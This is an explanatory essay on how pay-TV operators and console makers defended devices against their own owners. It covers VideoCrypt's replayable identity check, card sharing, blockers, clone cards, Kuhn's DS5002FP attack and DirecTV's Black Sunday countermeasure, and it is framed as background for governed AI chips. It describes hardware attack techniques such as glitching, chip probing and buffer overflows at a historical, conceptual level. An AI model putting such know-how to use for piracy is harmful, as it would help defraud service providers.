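# Protecting pay-TV cards and game consoles against their own owners, and what the record means for governed AI chips

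## Why would a maker defend a device against the person who owns it?

For more than thirty years, pay-television operators and makers of game consoles have put devices into people's homes that enforce rules on the people who live there. A pay-TV card, which is a plastic card with a small computer chip inside, lets a receiver unscramble only the channels its holder has paid for. A console is meant to run only the games its maker has approved. The owner can open either device, measure it and try again after every failure, with nobody from the company watching. Because the attacker is the owner, the maker's first line of defence is tamper resistance, which means making a device hard to open, read or alter. The record of that defence now interests people outside television and games because some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence depend on governed AI chips. These are data-center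 processors with built-in mechanisms that would enforce or report on rules about their use, inside buildings that the regulated company controls.

### Income that depends on hardware in the customer's home

A satellite signal reaches every dish in its footprint, which can cover most of Europe, so the operator cannot keep it from households that have not paid. Operators therefore scramble the picture and give each subscriber a card that computes the keys for the channels in the subscription, an arrangement the trade calls conditional access. This created a market for forged cards, as Anderson (2020) explains in the *Tamper Resistance* chapter of *Security Engineering*. An operator had usually bought film rights for only one or two countries and could not sell cards in the others that received the signal, so some viewers could not subscribe legitimately even if they were willing to pay. Selling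 forged cards to such viewers was legal in some places, including Canada until 2002.

A console maker's reason comes from how it prices the machine. People in the games business have long believed that Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo sell consoles at no profit or at a loss and earn the money back on games, including a standard 30% cut of what other companies' games bring in. In 2021, at the trial between the game company Epic and Apple over app-store fees, a Microsoft executive testified that the company had never earned money on the sale of an Xbox itself, as GeekWire reported. Apple asked the court to find her not credible because she had produced no documents, and according to Axios' *Gaming console losses are a hot topic at Epic v. Apple trial*, none of the three makers publishes a breakdown. A 2019 Microsoft analysis disclosed at the trial put Sony's loss on hardware at 34% late in the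 life of the PlayStation 4 and Nintendo's profit on its Switch business at 6%. These are a competitor's estimates, but if the Nintendo figure is roughly right, a loss on the machine cannot be the whole motive for locking it. Nintendo also loses its share of game revenue whenever an owner plays a copied game.

In 2026 the subsidy has become harder to sustain. Xbox's *Next 100 Days* (2026), a June memo from the heads of Microsoft's games division, lists "hardware subsidy" among the items on which the division spent over $20 billion in five years. According to the memo, the price of storage components more than doubled between the previous autumn and February and has doubled again since, and hardware needs a new business model. Sony does not want to sell hardware at significant losses either, as Lowry (2026) reported later that month in *PlayStation maker Sony wants to avoid selling hardware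 "at significant losses"*. Gamereactor's *Rumor* repeats journalist Jez Corden's claim that Microsoft loses about $150 on each current Xbox. Nobody has confirmed the number, but Corden's argument does not depend on it. If owners could buy their games from any shop, he argues, the maker would have to charge for a console what other firms charge for a PC. The lock prevents this and so lets the maker sell the console at a discount. The 3DO Multiplayer of 1993 is a rough example of a console sold without that discount. The electronics firms that built it under licence asked $700, well above the price of rival machines, and few people bought one.

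### The owner as attacker

On a desktop computer, one person usually controls the processor, data, programs and screen. Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, pointed out that smart-card systems divide this control among parties who may be hostile to one another, and they called each division a split. The cardholder carries the card, the data owner controls the data on it, and the issuer hands it out and decides what it contains at the start. Someone else may own the terminal the card goes into, and the firms that made the chip and wrote the software can cheat too. With an electronic purse, the customer is the cardholder and the bank is the data owner, so a customer who manages to change the stored balance creates money. Pay-TV is worse for the data owner because the subscriber also has the terminal. A designer therefore can't rely on the set-top box and the card to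 check each other, since the same adversary has both.

Schneier and Shostack's preferred remedy is to split a card's roles among fewer parties. The simplest way is to make the cardholder the data owner, since nobody needs to defend data against its owner. A pay-TV operator cannot do this, because a subscriber who owned the key would have no reason to keep paying.

Cardholders are so dangerous, on this account, because they can run any experiment they like on a card and can destroy cards to learn how they work. Someone attacking over a network sees only what the device sends out, and the company can notice repeated attempts and cut them off. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) describe how a Cambridge team worked out the layout of Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks by etching chips away one layer at a time. Work of this kind usually takes about six chips before the team gets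 the layout right. An owner can buy that many cards, whereas a thief with one stolen card would have to get it right on the first try.

Owners can also attack a card by measuring the current it draws while it computes. In 1998 the cryptographer Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to work out a card's secret key from these measurements, and Anderson recounts that every smart card then on the market was highly vulnerable.

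Owners can also retry an attack without limit. Kuhn did this to the DS5002FP, a processor that some pay-TV systems and payment terminals used to protect their secrets. A European signals agency had called it the most secure processor on general sale. The chip kept its program encrypted in external memory. Kuhn fed it guesses at encrypted instructions, watched how it reacted, reset it and guessed again, hundreds of times a second, until he knew enough to make the chip send out the contents of its memory. He did not open the protective packaging or exploit a weakness in the cipher. The project took less than three months in a student laboratory, using an ordinary computer and about $300 worth of other equipment.

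An owner who has broken the device can tell everyone else how, so the next person does not need to spend three months on it. A break is repeatable if others can easily apply it to many more devices, and repeatable breaks are the kind that cost a maker significant money.

### Attacker classes and unsupervised access

Anderson and Kuhn report a ranking of attackers that IBM engineers proposed in 1991. Class I attackers are "clever outsiders", who are often very intelligent but may lack knowledge of the system. They have moderately sophisticated equipment and tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Class II attackers are "knowledgeable insiders", who have specialised training and experience, potential access to most of the system, and often very good instruments. Class III attackers are "funded organisations", which can assemble teams of specialists, including class II attackers, pay for the most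 advanced tools, and design new attacks after studying the system in depth. The attack on the DS5002FP was a class I attack by this ranking. In 2020, Anderson called the ranking a bit dated because outsiders can now rent the laboratory instruments that used to distinguish funded organisations, some for about a hundred dollars an hour.

The classes rank attackers by skill and money. Anderson and Kuhn put more weight on access: "The critical question is always whether an opponent can obtain unsupervised access". Their example is the security module that banks used to check customers' PINs, a sort of safe with a computer in it. A service engineer could disable its alarms on one visit and take the cryptographic keys on the next. Banks tolerated this weakness because the module stood in a computer room, where staff watched it and controlled visits. A pay-TV card has no such supervision, and its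 attacker has several cards to work on.

Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two designs for hardware that must withstand a class III opponent whom nobody supervises, and both came from arms control. One was a set of missile sensors for the SALT II treaty, which never went into use. The other was a seismic sensor for verifying a nuclear test ban. Engineers put it in a steel tube, sank the tube in a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, and inspectors could turn up at random. Even so, the sensor only had to show that somebody had tampered with it, which is easier than preventing tampering. Where the loss of a key must be prevented with near certainty, as with the codes that arm nuclear weapons, Anderson and Kuhn advised using explosives and guarding the device as well. A senior agency official who had read their draft agreed that no chip will keep its contents from a capable and motivated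 opponent, and that a designer can at most impose cost and delay.

That 1996 view needs some qualification. Between 2000 and 2005 Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the IBM 4758, a later bank module whose circuits sit inside a membrane of fine conducting tracks, so that anyone cutting through it is likely to trigger the erasure of the keys. They never worked out how to attack the hardware, but they found that a programmer with access to the host computer could extract keys by sending the module a series of permitted commands that its designers had not thought through. So physical protection can be very good, but the 4758 has its own battery and is used in a bank. A smart card draws its power from the reader, so on a workbench its alarms don't work until somebody powers the card.

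A card also has to be cheap and survive ordinary use. Industry executives told Anderson that until about 1995 none of their customers would pay for serious protection. One family of card chips had a detector for abnormally slow clock signals, a sign that someone is stepping through the program piece by piece. Anderson and Kuhn report that ordinary fluctuations at power-up triggered the detector so often that the card's operating system stopped using it.

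### Keeping a secret, and running only approved software

A pay-TV card has to keep a secret from its holder, while a console has to run only software that its maker approved, whether or not anything inside it is secret.

A smart card is a complete small computer, with processor, memory and a serial connection, on a single chip of at most about 25 square millimetres. Part of its memory, usually EEPROM or flash, keeps its contents without power. This memory holds the remaining units on a prepaid phone card and the keys on a pay-TV card. An attacker can read it directly by probing, which means exposing the surface of the chip, resting a very fine needle on one of the wires between processor and memory, and recording the data that pass along it.

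A console's protection starts with a digital signature, a number that the maker computes from a program with a private key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If somebody alters even one character of a game, the check fails. In a procedure called secure boot, each program verifies the maker's signature on the next one before running it, so the start-up code checks the operating system and the operating system checks the game. The chain begins with the boot ROM, the first code that the processor runs. The factory builds this code permanently into the silicon, so an attacker cannot replace it, but neither can the maker correct a mistake in it once the console is on sale.

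Some consoles add a hypervisor, a small program that sits beneath the operating system and the games and controls which memory each of them may use. A flaw in a racing game may then let an attacker take over the racing game without handing over the machine. Chips may also contain one-time fuses, tiny links that the maker can break once and that should then stay broken. A card factory, for instance, may test a new chip with a routine that reads out its entire memory, and afterwards blow a fuse so that no customer can call the routine again. (Anderson notes that attackers have found such a fuse and bridged it with two needles.)

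An attacker who cannot forge a signature can try to disrupt the signature check by glitching the chip. Glitching means disturbing a chip's power, clock or reset for an instant so that it skips or garbles an instruction. In Anderson and Kuhn's example, a card counts down as it sends a reply of fixed length. If a glitch disrupts the count, the card keeps sending past the end of the reply and outputs the rest of its memory. On a console, the garbled instruction might be the one that halts the machine when a signature is wrong.

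These two jobs fail in different ways. Someone who reads out every bit of a console's signature check finds only the public key, which can check programs but not sign them. The private key never left the maker. Anderson and Kuhn found some solace in this, because public-key methods can reduce the secrets a whole system depends on to a few signing keys, which a company can guard properly. An owner can still attack the check itself. Consoles also hold some secret keys, for decrypting games among other things, so the division is less clean in practice than in theory.

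### Why one opened device can be enough

Every subscriber to a channel receives the same scrambled picture, so every genuine card must produce the same control word, the short-lived key that unscrambles the picture for the next few seconds. The cheap way to do this is to put the same key or algorithm, called a global secret, in every card. An attacker who extracts it from one card can make counterfeits for anyone who wants to buy them, as pirates did with VideoCrypt, the system behind British satellite television in the early 1990s. An attack can therefore be very profitable even if it ruins a dozen cards and costs far more than a subscription. Anderson contrasts pay-TV cards with bank cards, where a break lets the attacker loot one account, and with mobile phone SIM cards, whose owners would gain only the ability to charge calls to themselves.

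A maker can also use one secret per batch of devices, a middle course between one for all and one for each. American engineers designing code locks for portable nuclear charges worried that a technician changing the power supply might learn the code, so they gave the same code to only a small batch of weapons. A pay-TV operator could divide its cards the same way, so that a pirate who opened one card would get only that batch's secrets. But all the cards would still have to produce the same control word, which subscribers could pass on.

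A single flaw can compromise every console of a model, even if the consoles share no secret, because they share a design. A mistake in the boot ROM is present in every unit of that revision. The harm depends on how much work it takes to break each additional console. Owners can copy a software break for free, but many will not bother if they have to solder a circuit to the main board.

Anderson and Kuhn concluded that a prudent engineer designs a system so that the penetration of a moderate number of devices is not disastrous. For cards and consoles, this has meant adding renewal, detection and server-side enforcement to the chip's own defences. Renewal restores protection after a break through new keys, software, cards or hardware revisions. A pay-TV operator, for example, can post out new cards without replacing the more expensive receivers. Detection means recognising altered or counterfeit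 devices by their behaviour. Schneier and Shostack thought that the computers a company uses to monitor its cards and terminals did more against fraudulent terminals than anything on the card. Server-side enforcement means withholding a service the device needs, using servers the owner does not control. Schneier and Shostack give the example of a phone card that carries only an account number, while the phone company keeps the balance on its own computers. A cardholder who reads out everything on the card learns only his own account number, though he could still try to guess or steal someone else's. A pay-TV operator cannot withhold the picture this way from a satellite receiver, which picks up the broadcast without contacting a server, but a console maker can withhold online play.

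## How did pay-TV smart cards work, and how were they broken?

British Sky Broadcasting (BSkyB) used a conditional-access system called VideoCrypt for its analogue satellite channels until October 2001. BSkyB and VideoCrypt's developer, News Datacom, both belonged to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation. Pirates and hobbyists attacked the card, the decoder, the messages between them and the picture itself. Much of what outsiders know about these attacks comes from Markus Kuhn, whose attack on the DS5002FP chip came up in the previous section. He began writing about VideoCrypt as a student in Germany and later worked at Cambridge.

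### From a 32-byte message to a picture

VideoCrypt scrambled an analogue picture by cutting each line at one point and swapping the two pieces. *Some technical details about Videocrypt* (Kuhn, 1996) gives the example of a line of ten dots, 0123456789, sent as 4567890123. For each line, the encoder chose one of 256 cut points, none of them close to the edge of the picture. A decoder with the list of cut points needed only enough memory to hold one line while it swapped the pieces back. The sound was not scrambled.

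The card supplied the number from which the decoder worked out the cut points. Kuhn, in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, a set of slides, and his 1996 text together give the sequence:

1. Several times a second, a computer at the broadcasting station put a 32-byte message into the invisible lines at the start of the television signal, much as teletext does.
2. The decoder corrected transmission errors and passed each message to the card.
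3. About every 2.5 seconds, one of these messages called for an answer. The card ran it through a secret hash function, a calculation that scrambles its input thoroughly, and returned a 60-bit control word.
4. The decoder combined the control word with a count of the picture frames. This gave a starting value for each frame, from which a pseudo-random number generator produced the cut point for every line.
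5. The station had done the same calculation before transmission, so the decoder's cut points matched the encoder's.

Anyone could tap the line between the decoder and the card and collect as many messages and answers as they liked. This did not help them predict the next answer, because the designers had chosen a hash function that nobody could feasibly reconstruct from examples.

The 32-byte messages also carried orders to individual cards, such as switching a channel on or off or changing a pay-per-view balance. One message could address up to sixteen cards. Four of its bytes were a signature, which the card checked before acting on an order. Unlike a console's public-key signature, this signature was an intermediate result of the same secret hash calculation, so every subscriber's card contained everything needed to forge one.

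The decoder contained no secrets. Cohen and Hashkes's US patent, *System for controlling access to broadcast transmissions*, presents this as an advantage, along with the fact that every card computes the same number and works in any subscriber's decoder. If a secret leaked, the operator could replace it by issuing new cards, without changing the decoders. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) notes that this is not usually possible in systems that build the same functions into the decoder. But the design also meant that all of BSkyB's cards shared a global secret.

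### An identity check that accepted replayed answers

Any card fitted any decoder, so the decoder needed a way to tell a genuine card from a counterfeit. VideoCrypt's designers chose a method by the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir that lets a card prove it holds a secret number without revealing the number.

The method uses arithmetic modulo N, which means keeping only the remainder after division by N. Squaring a number modulo N is easy. If N is the product of two large secret primes, p and q, nobody knows a practical way to get back from the square to the number without them. The card's issuer, who has p and q, gives each card a public number V, which is its card number, and a secret S such that

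S² = V mod N.

For each check, the card picks a random number R and sends the decoder X = R² mod N. The decoder then sends back a single bit, Q, which it has received from the broadcaster. The card must reply with

Y = R if Q = 0, or Y = R·S mod N if Q = 1.

The decoder squares the reply and accepts the card if

Y² = X mod N when Q = 0, or Y² = X·V mod N when Q = 1.

A small example shows that this works. Let p = 7 and q = 11, so N = 77, and let S = 5, so V = 25. If the card picks R = 9, then X is 81 mod 77, which is 4. For Q = 0 the card replies 9, whose square is 4 mod 77, which equals X. For Q = 1 it replies 45. The square of 45 is 2,025 and X·V is 100, and both leave a remainder of 23 when divided by 77.

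A counterfeit card without S can choose an X that lets it answer one value of Q correctly, but not both. It therefore fails half the time and has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty checks in a row. These odds hold only if R is new each time, because anyone who sees both replies for the same R can divide one by the other and get S (in the example, 45 divided by 9 is 5).

VideoCrypt's decoder kept no record of earlier checks, so it could not detect a card sending the same X again. According to Kuhn's slides, a pirate card needed only V, X and the two possible replies from any one genuine card, which it could then replay at every check without calculating anything. To collect both replies, somebody first had to get a genuine card to use the same R twice. The first generation of decoders did not even reject cards that failed the test.

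BSkyB could not fix this by changing cards, because the fault was in the decoders. Replaying a few recorded numbers requires no laboratory, so a class I attacker, the "clever outsider" in IBM's ranking, could do it. Even a correct test would have stopped only people who did not modify their decoders. One of the decoder's two processors handled all communication with the card, and its program was not protected against reading. Kuhn reports that attackers could reprogram this processor to compute the control words itself, with no card in the slot.

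### One subscriber's answers for everybody

All cards gave the same answers and the decoder added nothing of its own to the exchange, so one paying subscriber could supply control words to any number of receivers without cards. This is known as card sharing. It required sending only 60 bits every 2.5 seconds, or 24 bits a second, which a cable through a house or a simple radio link could carry. Kuhn's slides list live sharing as an old proposal that nobody had implemented, but describe a delayed version as common practice.

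In the delayed version, a subscriber recorded the control words for one programme and published them on a web page. A viewer without a card taped the scrambled broadcast on a home video recorder, downloaded the file and played the tape through a decoder, with a PC in place of the card to supply each control word at the right moment. The file for an hour of television was only about 17 kilobytes. If no subscriber had recorded the control words, the viewer could save the broadcaster's messages and send them to a card owner, who ran them through the card and sent back the control words.

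This was a clumsy way to watch television. Video tape distorted the colours a little, and a few recorders lost the hidden lines that carried the messages. It was also risky for the person who lent the card, because certain messages would permanently destroy a genuine card. BSkyB could never broadcast them, but a malicious stranger could slip one into a file of saved messages, so Kuhn advised card owners not to accept such files from anonymous senders. The card's answers might also identify its owner. A card sent its 60-bit control word in 64 bits, and the four spare bits could in principle carry information about the card, so Kuhn recommended clearing them before publication.

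New cards did not end the practice, because they too all had to give the same answers. Kuhn (2000), in *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7*, offered viewers delayed sharing when nobody had published the current card's algorithm. Delayed sharing requires a willing subscriber and some skill with a PC, so it is again within reach of a class I attacker, however well the chip is protected.

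Digital television kept the shared control word and extended it across different conditional-access systems. Under an arrangement called SimulCrypt, broadcasters can send one scrambled programme to receivers that use different systems, all of which recover the same control words. The EBU compares this to a large house with several front doors, each with its own lock. An attacker therefore needs to break only the weakest system. Card sharing later moved to the internet and became a live service. In a comment on an article about VideoCrypt on the electronics site Hackaday, a reader in the Netherlands recalls that card sharing spoiled his hobby, since there was no reason to break a system if friends could share a card. Streaming has since replaced much of satellite television, and managing subscriptions for streaming services is fairly straightforward, as Anderson writes in *Copyright and DRM*,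 another chapter of *Security Engineering*. A streaming company can refuse a customer before it sends any video.

### Blocking the switch-off signal

Some early pay-TV cards started with every channel enabled, and the operator broadcast signals to switch off the channels a subscriber had not paid for. The card had to write each change into its permanent memory. Writing took a higher voltage than reading, which the decoder supplied through a separate contact. Anderson and Kuhn report that subscribers covered this contact with tape. The card still computed control words but could not store an order to stop, so a subscriber could cancel the subscription and keep watching.

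Chip makers responded by generating the higher voltage inside the chip. This made the attack more expensive but still possible, because someone with a microscope and a laser can find and destroy the parts that generate the voltage. Destroying them also helps when examining the chip in a laboratory, because a chip that cannot write to its memory cannot erase its keys during the examination.

A subscriber could also intercept the deactivation order on its way to the card. Kuhn (1999), in *TV-Crypt Terminology and Introductory Literature*, a glossary for a mailing list of hobbyists, describes a "blocker", a device between decoder and card that checks the traffic and stops or changes any message about to deactivate the card. BSkyB's series 07 and 09 cards disguised the command code with only a very simple calculation, so such messages could be recognised without much difficulty. The signature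 on the message did not prevent blocking, because it let the card refuse a forged order but not detect that a genuine one had failed to arrive.

In early July 1994, members of the mailing list wrote Phoenix, a program that imitated a decoder and sent forged activation orders to genuine series 09 cards. BSkyB had switched to the 09 algorithm on 18 May, about seven weeks earlier. Forging the orders required the signature calculation, and anyone who had it could switch channels on without BSkyB's involvement. A blocker could then keep BSkyB from switching them off.

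Class I attackers used a strip of tape or a small circuit to block the operator's orders to stop. This worked because a card that received no orders kept its old permissions. In the VideoCrypt patent, Cohen and Hashkes had already described an alternative, a card that compares the date in the broadcast with an expiry date in its memory and, once that date has passed, puts the words YOUR CARD HAS EXPIRED on the screen. A subscriber with such a card gains nothing by blocking the operator's orders, because he also blocks the order that extends his subscription. He would have to forge an extension or alter the card.

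### Extracting the algorithm and selling clones

In early 1993 someone obtained the secret hash functions of several VideoCrypt broadcasters, including BSkyB. Most of these channels used the same algorithm and differed only in a 32-byte table of keys. Three years later Kuhn still did not know whether someone at the company that made the cards had leaked the functions or someone had read them out of the chip, which he considered very difficult but possible. If they were leaked, the attacker was a "knowledgeable insider", class II in IBM's ranking, and the episode is not evidence that the chip's physical protection failed.

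Once the pirates had the algorithm, they could sell clone cards, which were small circuit boards with a cheap processor that gave the right answer to each of the broadcaster's messages. A clone was much simpler than a real card. It had no code for switching channels on or off or for handling pay-per-view, so an order to deactivate had no effect on it. This simplicity also made clones detectable, because they reacted slightly differently from genuine cards to unusual messages, and BSkyB used these differences in its countermeasures.

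Kuhn replaced the card with a program, Season7, that made a PC answer the decoder as a card would. In April 1994 he released it to about ten people from an online discussion group. He named it after the seventh season of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which he wanted to watch on BSkyB. According to Hackaday, Germans could not get a subscription without a British address. People copied, extended and renamed the program, and in Britain they passed it around on floppy disks. Copies were free to make, but each user still needed an adapter between the PC and the decoder.

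BSkyB responded by changing the algorithm each time it changed the card. Series 09 replaced series 07 in May 1994, and series 10 replaced series 09 on 31 October 1995. Each change stopped all the clones from working. The new cards also fixed or avoided specific weaknesses. For instance, the 07 card sent back as many bytes as the decoder requested, so anyone who requested too many received part of the card's working memory. The 09 card could run tiny programs that BSkyB put into its messages. These programs jumped to points within deliberately obscure code that a clone maker would have to understand and imitate.

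For series 10, BSkyB added a second, custom chip to the card so that pirates would have to analyse it as well as the processor. Kuhn's slides show that some pirates took a genuine card, kept using its custom chip and replaced the processor with their own. They did not have to understand the custom chip, but each pirate device used up a genuine card.

Two commercial pirates, one in Ireland and one in Germany, independently reconstructed the series 10 algorithm. The algorithm never became public, so hobbyists could not update Season7. BSkyB and News Datacom (by then renamed NDS) took successful action against both pirates. According to Kuhn, specialists also broke series 11 and 12 but decided not to make this public. A card from after about 1995 may therefore have been broken even if no clone was on sale.

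Attackers read the chips in several ways. Amateurs and students, whom Anderson and Kuhn put in class I, could expose a chip and rest needles on it, and the two report that undergraduates had exposed chips successfully. But an attacker using only needles has to keep several of them in place on wires perhaps a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and usually records only the instructions that the chip happens to run while he is watching.

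A focused ion beam workstation removes much of this difficulty because it can cut the wires on a finished chip and lay new ones. An attacker can use it to disconnect nearly all of the processor from the memory, leaving only a part that steps through the addresses in order. The attacker can then read the whole memory with a single needle. The machines cost several million dollars, but semiconductor companies rented out time on them for comparatively little, and Anderson and Kuhn understood that some pay-TV pirates used them. A pirate business with good sales could therefore use class III equipment for a few hours without being a class III organisation.

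Kuhn concluded in his slides that pirates will reverse-engineer every security chip within weeks if they see a chance of a million dollars in profit. His account of VideoCrypt supports the claim about profit better than the claim about speed. Phoenix followed quickly on the 09 card, but in 1996 he wrote that after each change it "took a long time" to get at the new algorithm. In 2000 he thought that NDS, after years of exposure to pirates, probably made the most secure smart-card processors on the market, though he still considered breaking them "far from impossible" for a skilled specialist.

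Another system seems to have lasted much longer before being broken. In a talk at the end of 2016, the Canadian hacker Chris Gerlinsky explained how he had broken a platform common in North American cable television and also used by one of Canada's two satellite operators. As far as Gerlinsky knew, it had remained secure since its introduction in the 1990s. Some of the set-top boxes still in use were fifteen years old, and so was their security hardware. Hackaday's *33C3 Chris Gerlinsky Cracks Pay TV* (2016) lists among his methods exposing the chips, recovering their permanent program from images, and glitching with equipment he had built. He did it out of curiosity. He would be a class I attacker in IBM's ranking, so that class can include very skilled people.

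### The attack on the DS5002FP

The pirate device for series 10 cards used a DS5002FP as its substitute processor, presumably to keep the pirates' customers and competitors from copying what they had worked out. Kuhn's attack on this processor yielded all the secrets of some of the pay-TV systems that relied on it.

Analog Devices claims in the chip's data sheet that obtaining any information about the memory contents requires a "massive effort". The chip encrypts its external memory with a key that is different in every chip and is stored in a battery-powered register. An external alarm can trigger the chip to erase the key. The processor also makes dummy memory accesses to mislead anyone watching, and one version has an extra metal layer to block probing needles.

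None of these measures checked whether the bytes coming from memory were the ones the processor had put there. The processor decrypted and executed whatever arrived, so it reacted to Kuhn's guessed instructions. The chip encrypted one byte at a time, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so two bytes have 65,536 combinations. At more than 300 attempts a second, Kuhn could try them all in under four minutes. A guess with a recognisable effect let him tabulate how the chip decrypted bytes at one memory address. The next address typically took fewer than 2,500 attempts, and the search became faster as the table grew, until he could encrypt his read-out program so that the chip would run it.

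A better cipher would not have prevented this attack if it still worked on single bytes and the processor still executed anything it received. Kuhn also used this class I attack to defeat a code lock that Germany's federal agency for information security had provided as a challenge.

The separate key in each chip did not protect an operator that stored the same algorithm in all its devices, because Kuhn could read the algorithm from any one of them. According to the data sheet, the owner of a system can in this case change the secret contents frequently to reduce the value of whatever an attacker has extracted.

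### Genuine cards with altered permissions

DirecTV, an American digital satellite service, also used cards with a News Datacom security system. *Re: Fiat Shamir Zero Knowledge Test* (1995), a mailing-list post, reports that genuine DirecTV cards were turning up in Europe repainted as Sky cards, and infers that the two had the same built-in program. In the best-known attacks on DirecTV's later cards, the H and HU series, hackers altered cards that DirecTV had issued instead of using clones.

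The detailed account of this is a reader's comment under the Hackaday article. The reader says he took part, but nobody has verified his account. He recalls that the manufacturer left debugging functions in the processor of the first DirecTV cards, which gave full access. The H card that followed had a new processor and a separate circuit for decrypting the video. Before decrypting anything, the card checked a table in its memory of the channels the subscriber had paid for.

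The H card's software had a common flaw called a buffer overflow. One routine did not check whether the data it received fitted into the space set aside. Surplus data could overwrite neighbouring memory in a way that made the processor run it as instructions. Hackers used this to run their own program on the card and rewrite the table so that every channel counted as paid for.

DirecTV then broadcast code that examined the cards for such changes and disabled those it found. The hackers got back into the disabled cards by glitching the power supply, and reprogrammed them. The HU card had a different processor and an encrypted permanent program, but the commenter says that glitches in the power and clock opened it too. Later, he and others moved the card's program to a PC and used the genuine card only for its decryption circuit. This setup looked like a genuine card to code that tested the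 card's integrity, but the PC approved every channel.

In this arrangement nobody had to know how the decryption circuit worked, because it would decrypt for anyone who controlled the program that used it. DirecTV had protected the circuit better than the table that determined when it was used. The break could be repeated, but less easily than Season7, because every customer needed a genuine card and someone had to reprogram it, often again after each countermeasure. If the commenter's account is right, class I attackers did this too, and they had become very experienced by the end.

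### Recovering the picture without a card

Some people unscrambled the picture without any secret from a card. VideoCrypt only cut each line of the picture at one of 256 possible points and swapped the two pieces. Neighbouring lines are almost always nearly identical, so a computer can try every cut point for a line and keep the one that makes it best fit the line above. Kuhn's slides show a recognisable black-and-white picture produced by a refined version of this method, which measures how well the lines match at each offset and uses an edge detector to help find the cuts.

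In 1996 a fast PC needed many seconds to recover each frame. Parallel supercomputers came close to real time, and special hardware achieved it. But the picture quality was poor and the hardware cost much more than a subscription, so Kuhn did not think the method practical for everyday viewing. A class I attacker could recover single frames on a home computer, but few private viewers had the resources to watch live this way.

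He nonetheless expected that real-time image processing would eventually break every system of this type. VideoCrypt rearranged the parts of the picture but still broadcast all of them, and no new card could change that while the old decoders stayed in use. Digital broadcasting removed this weakness by compressing the picture and then encrypting the resulting data, so the signal no longer contained neighbouring lines that a computer could compare.

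## What did pay-TV operators do once a card was broken?

When pirates broke a card, the operator could still send a signal to every receiver by satellite or post a new card to every subscriber. A signal cost almost nothing to send and took effect at once, but pirates often recovered quickly. New cards gave longer relief but cost the American operator EchoStar about $10 each. Operators used both and also sued people. Neither signals nor new cards helped once pirates began copying the unscrambled picture instead of attacking the card.

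### Messages that clones got wrong

A countermeasure is a signal or update that the operator sends to disable pirate or altered devices. Kuhn gives two examples in his glossary. The operator can switch to alternative keys already in the genuine cards, which works if the clone makers copied only the keys in use at the time. The operator can also exploit mistakes in the clones' software.

BSkyB did the second of these by exploiting small differences between clones and real cards. A clone maker could test a product only against messages that BSkyB had already broadcast. If BSkyB sent a new kind of valid message, real cards handled it correctly, but a clone might compute the wrong control word and leave the picture scrambled. The clone maker then had to find out how a real card handled the message, correct the program and get the correction to customers.

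For the series 09 card, BSkyB built this into the design. A message could carry up to sixteen bytes of "nanocommands", the tiny programs described in the previous section. Some of them added steps to the secret hash calculation, so a clone that ignored them got the wrong answer. Others changed data in the card's memory that could affect what later nanocommands did. A clone therefore had to imitate each nanocommand and also have the right data in the right places, including data that earlier nanocommands had left there.

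Kuhn's glossary calls nanocommands an efficient way to produce many countermeasures, but his slides group obscure programming, customised processors and similar surprises together and give each only a few days of success. (The slides share their title with a talk that the University of Cambridge's *1997 seminars* (1997) dates to December 1997.) Both judgements can be right, because one trick might last only a few days, but BSkyB could send another for almost nothing, and each one made a clone a little more annoying to own.

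The main drawback was the risk to paying customers. BSkyB had to be sure that every genuine card would keep working after receiving a message it had designed to disrupt other cards.

### DirecTV's search for altered cards

DirecTV had a harder target, because the pirates' H cards were genuine cards with altered contents and did not produce the errors that a clone would. But DirecTV could reprogram a card by satellite through the receiver that held it. In the 1990s, according to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards*, the company used this ability to broadcast its program to find and disable altered cards.

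One such attack came at the end of an undercover operation. American customs agents, with the cooperation of DirecTV and NDS, had opened a website selling pirate cards to find out who was buying them for resale. They sold 3,195 cards to dealers and 382 to individuals, and took in more than $516,000. In early July 1999, after the sales had ended, DirecTV disabled all of these cards and most other known pirate versions, according to the Department of Justice's *Undercover Customs Operation Results in Charges and Pleas* (2000). Pirate cards cost about $325 to $425 at the time, so buyers lost a good deal of money. But hacked H cards were in wide use eighteen months later.

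Hackers responded to the search program by making their altered cards read-only, so that DirecTV could not write anything to them. BSkyB had met the same problem with blockers, since an operator can't get a harmful message to a pirate who refuses all of its messages.

### Black Sunday

DirecTV overcame this by making its messages necessary for a picture. It sent a few harmless bytes of data to all H cards and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them. A hacker could copy the bytes onto the card by hand or make the card writable again, but either way the card ended up with the new data.

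DirecTV repeated this many times. According to a reader's account in Slashdot's *DirecTV's Secret War On Hackers*, updates at first came about once a month, and hackers had adapted their software ten or fifteen minutes later. In the autumn of 2000 the updates began to arrive in batches, often weekly, and some hackers thought DirecTV was merely trying to wear them out. By November it had sent sixty-three updates, according to The Register.

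By then the hackers had realised that the bytes were pieces of a program. They analysed it and predicted that DirecTV could use it to disable pirate cards for good. One commenter on Slashdot says that experienced hackers had recognised this long before. Knowing this did not help much, because pirates who removed the pieces DirecTV had got them to install would lose the picture.

DirecTV sent a signal to disable pirated cards on the evening of Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. According to a hacking site's analysis cited by The Register, the signal wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that accepts data only once. A card stuck in such a loop can do nothing else. DirecTV had used loops before, and pirates had repaired the cards with devices called unloopers, which glitch a card to get it out of the loop. But they could not repair most of the cards hit on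 what they came to call Black Sunday.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Register wrote of "thousands" of cards. The Slashdot account puts the loss at 100,000 cards and 98% of the hackers' ability to steal the signal, but attributes both figures only to "some". Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* cites a pirate website's estimate that 75 to 80% of hacked cards were affected. Keough's *DirecTV Gets Aggressive on Signal Theft* gives a figure of "hundreds of thousands" of cards.

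DirecTV published no number and had no good way to arrive at one. A receiver's only connection back to the company was a telephone line that carried billing information, and hackers could unplug it. A DirecTV spokesman told Keough that the company could not determine whether a person was using a hacked card. It therefore did not know how many such cards existed before the attack or how many worked after it.

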